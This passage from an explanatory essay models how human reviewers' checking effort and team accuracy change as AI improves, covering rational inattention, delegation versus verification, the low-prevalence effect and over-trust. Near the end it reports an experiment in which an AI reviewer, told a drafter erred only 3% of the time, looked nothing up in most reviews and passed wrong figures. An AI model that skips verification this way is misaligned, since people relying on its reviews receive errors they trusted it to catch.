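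At exactly 60% she is indifferent, because the test's ten-point gain equals its cost. The example doesn't depend on how she breaks the tie. If a positive reading meant 61%, she would strictly prefer to stop, and her accuracy would be 68%. Boyacı and colleagues regard a model with this implication as "not credible, at least in our view". That is a judgment about plausibility, and the earlier sections explain why a sensible person would behave this way if the only available check is to open the file and read it, with no option of a partial check.

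Which model fits an office therefore depends on what checking an answer involves there. Entropy helps to decide this because it is the lowest average number of yes-or-no questions per item needed to settle every item, when one question can cover many items at once. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, entropy is 0.08 bits, so a reviewer who could ask such questions would need about eight for every 100 answers. At 14.1 minutes per bit, the reviewer would need an average of 1.1 minutes per answer to be certain about all of them, compared with 14.1 minutes if the AI were wrong half the time.

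An accounts clerk who compares the total of a hundred invoices with a bank statement is asking a question of this kind, and her work takes less effort as errors become rare. A claims reviewer who has to read each policy saves no effort, because the policy takes as long to read whether the AI errs in 1% of cases or in 50%. The fixed-cost model is closer to the truth for her, and a manager should expect team accuracy to drop as the AI improves. Reviewers who can skim, sample or sort probably fall between the two, with a drop smaller than F/L for a full check.

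### Laboratory tests

An experimenter who knows the right answer to each question can work out a person's posteriors from her choices alone. The person's average posterior for A when she chooses A is the share of those choices that were right. Economists have used such data to test the theory at several levels of detail.

Experiments support the model's broadest claim, that people pay more attention when more depends on it. In *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, Caplin and Dean (2014) developed a test that covers rational inattention along with models of search and sequential testing, and found that people in simple tasks adjust their attention to incentives. In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2017) also found behaviour that models with fixed attention can't explain.

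The Shannon model fits the evidence less well. Caplin and Dean's *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy* found that people's mistakes respond less to incentives than the model implies. In the published version of their paper, Dean and Neligh (2023) likewise found the data inconsistent with costs linear in Shannon entropy. They got the best fit from a generalisation that allows a more flexible response to incentives and makes some states harder to tell apart than others. The predicted fall in team error from 5% to 0.28% when the claims reviewer's stakes double is therefore probably much too large. A manager who has estimated λ at one level of stakes shouldn't use it to predict behaviour at another.

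The plateau doesn't require the full Shannon model. Suppose the cost of attention is the drop in some other measure of uncertainty, and that measure is the same whatever the reviewer believed beforehand. Her starting uncertainty is again outside her control, so the best posteriors still don't depend on q. With equal stakes and a measure that treats the two answers alike, team accuracy is still flat. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2022) introduced this family of costs, called *posterior-separable*. The 2017 version of Dean and Neligh's paper reports more support for this family than for entropy, which counts in favour of fixed posteriors. *Modeling information acquisition* (2025) describes a wider class that includes mutual information and posterior-separable costs as special cases. Under other costs in that class, the posteriors are not guaranteed to stay fixed as q changes.

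The direct test of fixed posteriors varies the prior, which is how likely each answer is before the person looks. Dean (2022), in *Rational Inattention Lecture 5*, describes one such test with 54 participants and priors from 50% to 85%. Posteriors should stay fixed only while the prior falls short of the posterior at which a person would make up her mind. Beyond that point, she should choose the likelier answer without looking. In AI review, these priors correspond to error rates from 50% down to 15%. Many deployed systems err less often than that, and a laboratory result at 15% is weak evidence for a forecast at 2%.

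An organisation can run the same test on its own reviewers by auditing accepted and overridden answers separately, before and after an upgrade. Suppose that with the old AI, which has a 20% error rate, 4% of accepted answers are wrong and 10% of overrides are mistaken. The two conditions then give m = 0.90/0.04 = 22.5 and f = 0.96/0.10 = 9.6. The ratio of their logarithms is about 1.4, so the reviewer behaves as if a missed error were about 1.4 times as bad as a false override. If her posteriors stay fixed, she will stop reading when the AI's error rate falls to 4%, the rate she now tolerates in the answers she accepts. If the upgrade lowers the AI's error rate to 8%, she should override 4.7% of answers instead of 18.6%, and team error should fall from 5.1% to 4.3%. If the audit after the upgrade finds that 7% of accepted answers are wrong instead of 4%, her posteriors have moved, and she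 has cut her attention by more than the model predicts.

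## Whether effort first rises and then falls

In most of the models so far, a better AI only reduces effort. The invoice clerk who checks fully or not at all saves q × d × L by checking, which shrinks as q falls. The clerk whose cost grows with the square of her detection rate chooses d = qL/k, so once she no longer finds every error, her detection rate falls in proportion to q. The employee in the model of Athey and colleagues gains most from his own work when the AI has failed, so he works less as failures become rarer.

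All of these people work hardest when the AI is poor. But a reviewer may ignore a very poor AI because she expects to discard its draft or expects its alarms to be false. As the AI improves, checking its work can become worthwhile, so her effort rises before it falls.

### Doing the task by hand, checking the draft or accepting it

Suppose an analyst writes credit summaries. Writing one by hand takes her 60 minutes (H, which in this section doesn't stand for entropy), and she always gets it right. Checking an AI draft takes ten minutes (F) and never misses an error, but if the draft is wrong, she has to write the summary by hand after all. If a wrong summary goes out, she loses 360 minutes (L). Her expected cost per summary is

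- H = 60 if she writes it by hand
- F + qH = 10 + 60q if she checks the draft
- qL = 360q if she accepts the draft unchecked

Checking beats writing by hand when F + qH is less than H, so it begins when

**AI accuracy = F/H = 10/60, or 16.7%**

Checking beats accepting when F + qH is less than qL, so it stops when

**AI error rate = F/(L − H) = 10/300, or 3.3%**

That is an AI accuracy of 96.7%. The second limit is the stopping threshold for a perfect check when repairing an error takes 60 minutes.

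| AI accuracy | By hand | Check | Accept | Her choice | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 64 | 324 | by hand | 100% |
| 20% | 60 | 58 | 288 | check | 100% |
| 50% | 60 | 40 | 180 | check | 100% |
| 90% | 60 | 16 | 36 | check | 100% |
| 96% | 60 | 12.4 | 14.4 | check | 100% |
| 97% | 60 | 11.8 | 10.8 | accept | 97% |
| 99% | 60 | 10.6 | 3.6 | accept | 99% |

Her checking time rises from zero to ten minutes, then falls back to zero. Her total working time never rises, because she saves more time on writing than she spends on checking.

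If the check is imperfect, team accuracy can fall both when she starts checking and when she stops. Suppose the check finds 80% of errors. Checking now costs her 10 + 120q, so she starts when the AI's accuracy reaches 58.3% and stops when it reaches 95.8%. When she starts, she switches from summaries that are always right to AI drafts, 41.7% of which are wrong. She misses a fifth of the wrong drafts, so team accuracy drops from 100% to 91.7%. It rises to 99.2% as the AI improves, then drops to 95.8% when she stops checking.

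### Who works by hand and who delegates

*Delegation and Verification under AI* puts the same three options into a more general model, in which a worker who redoes a wrong draft can also fail. Huang and colleagues describe each worker by two abilities. Verification reliability, α, raises the share of errors she finds for a given effort, and execution efficiency, β, lowers her cost of doing a task by hand. Their first theorem sorts workers into three regimes:

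- Manual work, for people who are efficient at the task but verify poorly.
- Pure delegation, in which the worker accepts the AI's output unchecked, for people who are inefficient at the task and verify poorly.
- Verified delegation for everyone else.

For someone who delegates, the net gain from verification effort s is

**(1 − p_a) × [B × p_w − C_w] × φ(s) − C_v(s)**

Here p_a and p_w are the success rates of the AI and of the worker alone, and B is how much more success is worth to her than failure. C_w is her cost of doing the task by hand, φ(s) is her chance of detecting an error, and C_v(s) is the cost of verifying. The first factor is the AI's error rate, so a better AI can only reduce verification among people who already delegate. Any rise in verification must come from people who used to work by hand.

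The paper's illustrative settings give B = 14 and p_w = 75%. Take a worker whose cost by hand is one unit of effort and whose α is 0.3. The formulas then give these results:

| AI accuracy | What she does | AI errors she finds | Verification effort | Total effort | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | by hand | – | 0 | 1 | 75% |
| 67% | verifies | 27% | 0.62 | 0.71 | 73.7% |
| 70% | verifies | 24% | 0.51 | 0.58 | 75.3% |
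| 80% | verifies | 6% | 0.11 | 0.13 | 81.0% |
| 85% | accepts | 0% | 0 | 0 | 85% |

The person hands the work over to the AI when it is about 66% accurate, and team accuracy then falls by nearly two percentage points. The loss is recovered by the time the AI is 70% accurate, and each improvement in the AI after that raises team accuracy.

A small difference in efficiency can create as sharp a gap in accuracy between two workers as a small difference in the ability to verify. Suppose two people both verify poorly, with α at 0.1, and the AI is 65% accurate. The paper's settings imply that they work by hand if the task takes them less than 1.4 units of effort. A worker who needs 1.35 units therefore works by hand and is right 75% of the time, while one who needs 1.45 passes on the AI's answers and is right 65% of the time.

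If the AI's accuracy rises to 70%, the cutoff falls to 0.7 and both workers accept its answers. The colleague improves by five points and the more efficient worker gets worse by five. She never checked, so her decline can't come from checking less. Huang and colleagues also find that a more capable AI can lower the quality of work from efficient workers who verify poorly. When they add a cost that grows with the square of the share delegated, some workers delegate only part of their tasks and the transition becomes smoother.

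The paper also shows how to estimate the model's quantities, using data on a clinician who read chest X-rays for 14 conditions. On 38 cases, she was right about all 14 conditions 44.7% of the time on her own and 39.5% of the time with the AI, compared with 36.8% for the AI alone. She worked about a third faster with it. By the model's estimates, she found only 9% of the AI's errors, although verification took up more than nine-tenths of her time with it, and she would have preferred to work without it. The model also predicts that she would start to delegate when the AI reached about 41% accuracy and stop verifying at about 43%, so a modest improvement in the AI could take her from working alone to accepting its answers unchecked. Thirty-eight cases are too few to support so precise a forecast, and the paper presents the exercise as an illustration of the method, not a test of the model.

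### Output that is wrong more than half the time

If a question has only two possible answers, an AI that is wrong 80% of the time is as useful as one that is right 80% of the time, because the reviewer can reverse every answer. But when an AI writes programs or summaries, knowing that a draft is wrong doesn't give the reviewer a correct one. She must decide whether to use the draft or discard it and do the work herself.

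If she doesn't look, she either uses every draft or discards every draft. Compared with someone who knows which drafts are wrong, she loses q(L − H) on average by using them all and (1 − q)H by discarding them all. A perfect check is therefore worth the smaller of the two:

**value of a perfect check = min[q(L − H), (1 − q)H]**

Checking a draft is most valuable when q, the chance that the draft is wrong, equals H/L, where H is the time the work takes by hand and L is the time lost to a wrong draft. If a wrong draft loses twice as much time as the work takes by hand, the value of checking peaks when the AI is right half the time. For the analyst, a wrong summary loses six times as much time as writing one takes, so the value peaks at 50 minutes, when the AI is 83.3% accurate. If checking a draft took her longer than 50 minutes, she would never do it. She would write every summary by hand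 until the AI reached 83.3% accuracy and then accept every draft, and team accuracy would fall from 100% to 83.3% in one step.

The attention model of the last section puts the peak of effort near the halfway point even when the stakes are lopsided. With equal stakes, the peak is exactly at the halfway point, where the reviewer is most uncertain before she looks. Take a reviewer with the claims reviewer's price of attention, 14.1 minutes per bit, who loses 60 minutes by discarding a good draft and an extra 60 by using a bad one:

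| AI accuracy | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort per draft (minutes) | 0 | 2.6 | 6.2 | 10.1 | 6.2 | 2.6 | 0 |

The right half of this table covers the range in which the claims reviewer's effort fell. With the analyst's stakes, where using a bad draft loses an extra 300 minutes, the model's effort peaks at an AI accuracy of about 55%. The model also implies that she would stop reading drafts only once the AI erred in about one of every 2.7 million, which is hard to believe. Laboratory subjects respond much less to incentives than this theory predicts, so the peak is more credible than the stopping point.

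### Looking for something rare

A reviewer looking for something rare may read none of her cases until an AI flags some of them. Suppose 2% of an insurer's accident claims are staged, and an investigator loses 60 minutes if she misses a staged claim or rejects an honest one. If attention takes as much effort as before, she reads a claim only if the chance that it is staged is between 5% and 95%. Without an AI, she approves every claim unread and is wrong 2% of the time.

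The insurer then buys an AI that raises an alarm on suspicious claims. Its sensitivity is the share of staged claims that set it off, and its specificity is the share of honest claims that don't. If both equal x, the chance that an alarm is true is

**0.02x / [0.02x + 0.98(1 − x)]**

| Sensitivity and specificity | Alarms per 1,000 claims | Chance that an alarm is true | Minutes per alarm | Minutes per 1,000 claims | Team error |
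|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | – | 0 | 2% |
| 80% | 212 | 8% | 1.4 | 300 | 1.5% |
| 90% | 116 | 16% | 4.7 | 550 | 0.8% |
| 98% | 39 | 50% | 10.1 | 400 | 0.24% |
| 99% | 30 | 67% | 8.9 | 260 | 0.17% |
| 99.9% | 21 | 95% | 0 | 0 | 0.10% |

At 80% accuracy, most alarms are false, and she gives each a quick look. At 98%, half are true, and she studies them most closely. At 99.9%, a claim that sets off an alarm has a 95.3% chance of being staged, which is just high enough for her to reject it without reading it. She never reads a claim that hasn't set off an alarm, because the chance that it is staged is below 1%.

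Team error falls throughout, but this depends on her being able to give each alarm as much or as little attention as she likes. Suppose instead that her only way to check an alarm is to open the whole file, which takes ten minutes and shows for certain whether the alarm is true. She then opens the file only when the chance that the alarm is true is between 17% and 83%. With the 99% AI she opens the file for every alarm and team error is 0.02%, but with the 99.9% AI she opens none and team error rises to 0.10%.

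Effort rises at first only if the investigator would ignore the claims without an AI. If missing a staged claim lost her 120 minutes instead of 60, she would read every claim even on her own, spending an average of 1.6 minutes per claim. The 80% AI would lower that to 1.2 minutes and the 90% AI to 0.9. So whether effort rises depends on the stakes as well as on how rare the problem is.

### When a machine makes people work harder

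Boyacı and colleagues found that a machine can add effort when a person is short of time, and the customs clerk from the last section shows why. The machine rules out half of all shipments, so two-fifths of those she still has to judge qualify, up from a fifth of all shipments.

| Price of attention (minutes per bit) | Effort per shipment without the machine | Effort per shipment with it |
|---|---|---|
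| 14.1 | 6.2 minutes | 4.8 minutes |
| 25 | 2.2 minutes | 4.2 minutes |
| 40 | none | 2.8 minutes |

A clerk with plenty of time would read carefully without the machine, so it saves her half of the reading. A very busy clerk would hold back every shipment unread, because too few qualify to justify a search. The machine makes reading worthwhile for her by removing the shipments that cannot qualify. In this example, the machine adds effort when the burden of attention is between about 19 and 103 minutes per bit. Above that range, she does not read even the shipments that pass. The proofs by Boyacı and colleagues also cover machines that make mistakes. With these machines, effort can also rise for a person who was nearly sure that a shipment was good, because a negative result gives her a reason to look.

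In the model, machine input never worsens the person's accuracy minus her effort on average. ESMT Berlin, where two of the three researchers work, therefore seems too harsh when it calls such input potentially "counter-productive" because it can increase effort and certain types of error. The busy clerk works harder because the extra effort is now worthwhile. The added time could still surprise an employer who bought the machine to save labour.

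A fall in effort can do more damage. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) prove in *Does AI Help or Harm?* that if the world has only two possible states, AI advice never lowers the average payoff of the final decision. This holds for any actions and payoffs, and for a broad family of attention costs that includes entropy. With three states, AI advice can lower the average payoff. In their treatment example, 10% of patients are severe cases, 30% are low-risk, and 60% shouldn't have the treatment. Treating a severe case gains 3, treating a low-risk patient gains 1, and treating a patient who shouldn't have the treatment loses 3.

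With their entropy cost, a doctor without an AI examines everyone to some extent, and the gain from her decisions is 364 per 1,000 patients. Suppose an AI then singles out all 100 severe cases and 50 patients who shouldn't be treated. Of the other 850, 35% would benefit from treatment, but only a little. Examining them is no longer worth her effort, so she leaves them all untreated. Her attention falls by almost three-quarters, and the gain from her decisions falls to 279. Chen and colleagues call this pattern concentrated shutdown. They also show that whenever harmful advice is possible, one can make advice steadily more informative so that decisions first get worse and then better.

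### Effort per alarm, per case and in total

Whether reviewers are working harder depends on how effort is measured. In the staged-claims example, effort per alarm peaks when the AI is 98% accurate, but effort per claim peaks at about 93%, because beyond that the number of alarms falls faster than the time spent on each one rises. Total effort also depends on the number of claims. If the insurer handled 1,000 claims with an AI that is 93% accurate and 2,000 with one that is 98% accurate, total reading time would rise from about 570 minutes to 790, even though effort per claim would fall.

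The choice of measure also matters for the analyst. Her logged review minutes rise when she starts checking drafts, but the hours on her timesheet fall because she writes fewer summaries by hand.

Before effort peaks, a manager will see people open AI output that they used to ignore and spend longer on each item. The analyst, for example, writes fewer summaries from scratch. People should also complain less about false alarms. After the peak, reviewers spend less time on each item, override the AI less and act on more alarms without reading them. A manager can't tell from either pattern whether accuracy has risen. The analyst with the imperfect check becomes less accurate when she starts checking, while the investigator with the 90% AI becomes more accurate as she reads more.

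A manager who looks only at the time log can also miss the peak, because the investigator spends 8.9 minutes per alarm with both a 96% AI and a 99% AI. The two AIs differ in how many of their alarms are true, which is a third for the first and two-thirds for the second. When both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a better AI raises attention per alarm if fewer than half of the alarms are true, and lowers it if more than half are. The manager can therefore audit the alarms to predict whether the next upgrade will raise or lower the investigator's attention.

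A rise in effort after one upgrade is a poor guide to the next because two separate conditions govern checking. For the analyst, a perfect check has to be worth more than its cost in both of these ways:

- (1 − q)H > F, so that the draft is right often enough to save her the writing
- q(L − H) > F, so that the draft is wrong often enough to be worth checking

A better AI makes the first condition easier to meet and the second harder. If checking rises after an upgrade, the first condition used to fail and now holds, but we can't tell from this how close the second is to failing. When the AI's accuracy goes from 10% to 60%, the analyst starts to spend ten minutes checking each draft. Her checking time stays the same as accuracy rises to 90%. At 97%, she stops checking, and three in every hundred summaries go out wrong, where none did before.

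## When errors become rarer, harder to find or underestimated

In most of the models so far, the reviewer knows how often the AI errs, and a minute of checking is as likely to expose a given error after an upgrade as before it. Both conditions can fail in real upgrades. A better AI may leave subtler errors, people tend to overlook things they rarely see, and a reviewer may overestimate the new AI. In each case, more errors get through than the earlier calculations predict.

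### What prevalence refers to

*Error prevalence* is how often the thing a reviewer is looking for occurs among the items she reviews. When she checks an AI's work for errors, prevalence is the AI's error rate, q, which falls with every upgrade. In a screening clinic, prevalence normally means the share of patients who have the disease, which doesn't depend on which AI the clinic uses.

The two meanings are hard to separate when an AI sorts cases before a person sees them. Suppose 100 of a clinic's 10,000 mammograms show cancer. The clinic's current AI correctly classifies 90% of the images with cancer and 90% of the healthy ones, and its replacement raises both figures to 98%.

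| | Old AI | New AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers among all images | 1% | 1% |
| AI error rate | 10% | 2% |
| Cancers among images the AI clears | 0.11% | 0.02% |
| Cancers among images the AI flags | 8.3% | 33% |

A radiologist who double-checks the images the AI cleared is now looking for cancers that are five times rarer, while one who examines the flagged images finds cancer four times as often. Research on rare targets has mostly varied how often a tumour or a weapon appears, so it applies most directly to the cleared images, where the AI's only possible errors are missed cancers. Applying it to someone who reviews invoices or financial briefs also assumes that people treat a rare mistake like a rare tumour.

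### Errors that take longer to find

In Lijo's constant-hazard model, the team error rate above the stopping threshold is κ/(c − R), where κ is the average time it takes to find an error, c is the time a missed error wastes later and R is the time a repair takes. If κ is 5 minutes, c is 600 minutes and R is 10 minutes, the team error rate is 0.85%. If a new AI's errors take 10 minutes to find, the team error rate rises to 1.7%, even if the new AI makes fewer errors, as long as the AI's own error rate is above 1.7%.

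The reviewer's effort may hardly change. Suppose the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 5%, but errors become harder to find and κ doubles. Her best check shortens from 12.3 minutes to 10.8, and the team error rate doubles. If she doesn't notice that the errors have become harder to find, she checks for only 8.9 minutes and the team error rate is 2.1%. At an AI error rate of 2%, harder errors also shorten her best check, from 4.3 minutes when κ is five to 1.7 minutes when κ is ten, because checking finds so few errors.

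An upgrade can raise the team's error rate even if the new AI makes no new errors. Suppose 8% of the old AI's drafts contain an easy error, which takes two minutes to find on average, and another 2% contain a hard one, which takes 20. If checking time and missed errors are weighed as before, the reviewer does best to check each draft for 7.4 minutes. She finds nearly all of the easy errors and 31% of the hard ones, and the team error rate is 1.6%. The new AI makes only the hard errors. The first minute of checking would now save her only about 0.6 minutes, so she stops checking. She misses the hard errors she used to catch while looking for easy ones, and the team error rate rises to 2%. If the upgrade had instead cut both kinds of error to a fifth, she would have checked for 3.3 minutes and the team error rate would have fallen to 0.64%.

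So it matters a great deal which errors an upgrade removes, but there is little evidence about that. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people who evaluated language models' answers had trouble detecting logical contradictions and subtle biases. Evaluators tended to trust fluent, well-structured answers, and often skimmed them or matched keywords instead of analysing them. But the study doesn't compare older models with newer ones, so the claim that better models leave harder errors is still an assumption. Some kinds of error are certainly easier to find than others. When Lijo planted wrong figures in financial briefs, his AI reviewers caught 89% of those copied from another company, which left a visible duplicate in the brief, and between 44% and 67% of the other kinds. If a drafting model stopped copying figures from the wrong company but still made the other errors, reviewers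 would catch a smaller share of its errors.

An organisation can test the assumption on its own work by mixing errors that an audit found in the old AI's output with errors it found in the new AI's, then having the same reviewers look for them without knowing which AI made each one. If the reviewers take longer to find the new AI's errors, κ has gone up.

### Errors that people overlook because they are rare

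In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searched pictures for a tool among other objects. When half of the pictures contained a tool, they missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. It has since turned up in searches of baggage scans, mammograms and pictures of skin lesions, and among drivers looking for hazards.

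The best evidence on experts comes from a hospital's breast-screening service. For *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the images the radiologists read in that period showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the added cancers. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 images in one sitting, with cancer in half the images, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six. The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence, and no radiologist in the clinic read all the cases. But Evans and colleagues argue, reasonably, that people should if anything try harder when they think the patients are real.

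Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They used signal detection theory to separate *sensitivity* (how well people can tell targets from other things) from *criterion* (how much evidence they want before they report a target). Rarity had no reliable effect on sensitivity, but it made the criterion much stricter, by 1.8 standard deviations on average. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. Shifts were larger in small studies than in big ones, so the true shift may be smaller.

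This helps to explain why some early studies of radiologists seemed to find no effect. Evans and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment in which prevalence didn't change the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well readers separate healthy from diseased cases whatever their criterion. A reanalysis later found that the readers' confidence ratings had shifted. They could tell the cases apart equally well, but would presumably have reported fewer as diseased.

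A stricter criterion for judging an output wrong is partly sensible, because when wrong outputs are rare, a faint sign of trouble is more likely to be a false alarm. Suppose a reviewer misjudges 16% of right outputs and 16% of wrong ones when the AI errs half the time, and always sets the criterion that minimizes her total mistakes. With the same effort, she misses 54% of errors when the AI errs in 10% of outputs and 83% when it errs in 2%. Yet the team's error rate, including right outputs she wrongly overrides, falls from 7.0% to 1.8%, because there are far fewer errors to miss. The same holds for the experiments. The radiologists' miss rate was 2.5 times higher at 1% prevalence than at 50%, but there were 50 times fewer cancers to miss.

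The low-prevalence effect therefore reduces the gain from a better AI, and is most likely to turn it into a loss when the reviewer is also putting in less effort. The size of this reduction depends on how fast misses rise as errors become rarer. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) found that detection follows the logarithm of how often a target appears, so each halving of the frequency raises misses by about the same amount. The rise in misses from 7% to 30% over a fiftyfold fall in frequency is about four percentage points per halving.

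Suppose an upgrade cuts the AI's error rate from 10% to 5%. The reviewer comes across errors at the rates in Lijo's model, and the share of these that she recognises falls from 95% to 91% after the upgrade.

| AI error rate | How she responds | Errors she comes across | Share of those she recognises | Team error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | before the upgrade | 92% | 95% | 1.3% |
| 5% | as before | 92% | 95% | 0.7% |
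| 5% | checks for less time | 83% | 95% | 1.1% |
| 5% | recognises fewer errors | 92% | 91% | 0.8% |
| 5% | both | 83% | 91% | 1.2% |

With both responses, halving the AI's errors improves the team's work by only about 6%. If she recognised 85% of errors after the upgrade, team error would rise to 1.5%, although neither response alone would raise it.

The four points probably overstate what rarity adds to the effect of reduced effort, because the low-prevalence effect comes partly from people giving up sooner when they look for rare things. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites eye-tracking studies in which radiologists never looked at the area around the cancer in more than a third of their misses. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses to drifting attention, based on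 tests of 60 people with targets in 10% or 50% of displays. A model of effort already counts the time that reviewers save by giving up early, so rarity adds only the stricter criterion and the drifting attention, neither of which appears in a log of review times.

#### Feedback and planted errors

Office reviewers may also be less prone to the effect than laboratory subjects, because most people who review AI output learn about a missed error weeks later or never. Caruso and colleagues found a much larger shift in studies where people learned after every trial whether they had been right, which constantly reminded them how rare the targets were. They also describe experiments on recognising cancerous blood cells in which, without such feedback, neither novices nor experts became reliably stricter about what counted as a target. In some tasks where people sort items one at a time, they instead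 widen their idea of what counts as a target as clear examples become scarce. A reviewer who no longer sees wrong sums might then start to object to the wording.

In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) applies the finding to AI review, arguing that reviewers check less when errors are rare and disproportionately miss the rare ones. Naito bases this argument on earlier literature, not a new measurement. Lijo's experiment can't settle it either, because hardly any of the briefs at his lowest error rates contained an error.

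The effect makes it harder to measure detection by planting errors. If an AI errs in 1% of outputs and an auditor plants errors in another 20%, the auditor learns how well reviewers detect errors when errors are common. The hospital study avoided this problem by adding its cases so slowly that the share of images with cancer rose only from 0.3% to 1%. Planting many errors can still help counter the effect. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which a short burst of frequent targets, with feedback, made people more willing to report a target, and the change lasted into later blocks where targets were rare.

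A single kind of error can also be rare even when errors overall are not. Players in a game who searched for 78 kinds of illegal item found only 27% of the items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, but 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Reviewers can therefore have a high average detection rate and still miss most instances of an unusual and perhaps serious mistake.

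### Over-trust in Lijo's model

*Over-trust* means believing the AI's error rate is lower than it is. If the true rate is q and the reviewer believes it is q/m, she over-trusts the AI by a factor of m. Believing the rate is lower never makes her check for longer, so over-trust never reduces the number of errors she misses.

Lijo's Proposition 3 gives the size of the effect for a constant hazard rate. She checks until she thinks that the chance of an undetected error has fallen to q†. It is really m times as high, so

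**team error rate = m × q†**

She saves κ ln m minutes of checking on each draft. The extra errors, (m − 1)q† per draft, each waste a further c − R minutes, which makes κ(m − 1) minutes in all. Her net loss is

**κ(m − 1 − ln m) minutes per draft**

With κ at five and m at 10, she appears to save about 12 minutes a draft, but the missed errors leave her 33.5 minutes worse off. If she instead overestimates the error rate by the same factor of 10, she wastes only seven minutes, all on needless checking.

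These formulas hold only while she still checks something, which requires q > m × q†. Suppose an upgrade lowers the AI's error rate from 5% to 2%. The reviewer knew the old rate, but she has heard so much praise of the new AI that she estimates its error rate at 0.5%.

| | Before | After, if she knew the true rate | After, believing 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI error rate | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| Time spent checking a draft | 8.9 min | 4.3 min | none |
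| Team error | 0.85% | 0.85% | 2% |
| Expected minutes lost to checking, repairs and errors | 14.4 | 9.5 | 12.0 |

She stops checking when she thinks the new AI's error rate is below 0.85%. Because she underestimates that rate by a factor of four, she would check only if it were at least 3.4%, and it is lower than that. She therefore checks nothing and misses all of the AI's errors. She loses 2.5 minutes a draft compared with knowing the true error rate, but she is still better off than before the upgrade, so her own experience gives her little reason to suspect a problem. A smaller underestimate could also have stopped her checking.

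If a reviewer had always over-trusted the AI by the same factor, the team's error rate would not have risen as long as she kept checking, because m × q† doesn't depend on the AI's error rate. In this model, an upgrade lowers the team's accuracy when it raises her trust by more than the AI's record justifies.

Lijo also tested over-trust on his AI reviewer. When its instructions gave the drafter's error rate as 3% instead of the true 30%, the model looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. Given the true rate, it looked something up in every review and let no wrong figure through. Warning it to treat the stated record as unverified didn't help. In 26 of 40 reviews it noted that the 3% was unverified and then checked nothing. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the figure, so all the harm came from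 looking less. People might do worse, because the low-prevalence experiments suggest that someone who expects no errors also dismisses some of the signs of error she sees.

### How a reviewer can come to over-trust an AI

A reviewer can come to over-trust an AI without believing its advertising, if she judges it only by the errors she finds. Suppose she does this in Lijo's model and adjusts her checking time whenever her estimate changes. If the AI errs in 5% of drafts, her estimate settles at 3.9%, she keeps checking, and the team error rate is 1.1%. If the AI errs in 3%, she first finds errors in about 2.2% of drafts, lowers her estimate to that, checks less and finds fewer still. After seven such revisions she stops checking, and all the errors get through. An upgrade from 5% to 3% would nearly triple the team error rate. With Lijo's numbers, she ends up not checking whenever the AI's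 error rate is below four times q†, or 3.4%.

Qi and Wang give other reasons why wrong beliefs persist. An AI's performance varies so much from task to task that experience with one task does little to help people predict its performance on another, and new models arrive before people have learned the limits of the old ones. People also often find out whether the AI was right only when they follow it, so they learn little when they override it.

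### The scaling paradox

Qi and Wang build their model on the *scaling law*, the empirical regularity that an AI system's errors fall as a power of its size. If N is the size, measured in computing power or parameters, the AI fails on a project with probability

**q = N^(−α), or e^(−αs) with s = ln N**

The exponent α measures how well extra size translates into success on the task at hand. Workers can roughly estimate the size s from a model's version or price, but they have to guess α. A worker who guesses twice the true value believes the failure rate is q² instead of q, so she thinks an AI that fails on 40% of projects fails on only 16%.

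The table compares two workers who both want as many successful projects as possible. The first is the worker described earlier, who divides a 40-hour week among projects, takes 45 minutes to set up each one and needs five minutes on average to find an error. The second is a colleague who doubles α.

| AI failure rate | Rate the over-trusting worker believes | Successes a week, correct belief | Successes a week, over-trust | Share that fail, correct belief | Share that fail, over-trust |
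|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no use) | 100% | 38.3 | 38.3 | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| 60% | 36% | 40.1 | 39.4 | 8.4% | 14.6% |
| 40% | 16% | 41.6 | 38.4 | 8.7% | 23.8% |
| 32% | 10% | 42.5 | 36.6 | 8.9% | 31.2% |
| 20% | 4% | 44.6 | 42.7 | 9.3% | 20% |
| 10% | 1% | 48.0 | 48.0 | 10% | 10% |

A worker with correct beliefs completes more successful projects with each improvement in the AI. The over-trusting worker also gains at first, but her successes fall as the AI's failure rate drops from 60% to 32%, and she ends up with fewer than she had without AI. By then she reviews each project for only a few seconds. Once she stops reviewing altogether, she has no review effort left to cut, so every later improvement in the AI helps her. At failure rates of 10% or lower, the two workers do equally well because reviewing isn't worthwhile even for the worker with correct beliefs. Qi and Wang call this last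 region the "AGI regime", though the AI may still fail on one project in ten.

They prove that such a fall occurs whenever the ratio of believed to true α exceeds a threshold that depends on the set-up time. With the numbers here, a ratio of about 1.8 is enough to push the worker's output below what it would be without AI. A worker who underrates the AI never sees her output fall. She reviews for too long, so when a better AI leads her to review less, she gets closer to the best amount. Her output rises but stays below that of a worker with the right belief.

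The paradox depends on how the worker misjudges the failure rate. By doubling α, she underestimates failures by a factor of 1.7 when the true rate is 60%, 3.1 when it is 32% and 10 when it is 10%, so the factor rises as the AI grows. If the factor were constant, as in Lijo's model, it would have to be above five in this example before a better AI reduced her output. Whether workers' beliefs drift this way as models grow is an empirical question that the proof doesn't answer, and evidence that people overrate AI at one moment isn't enough to answer it.

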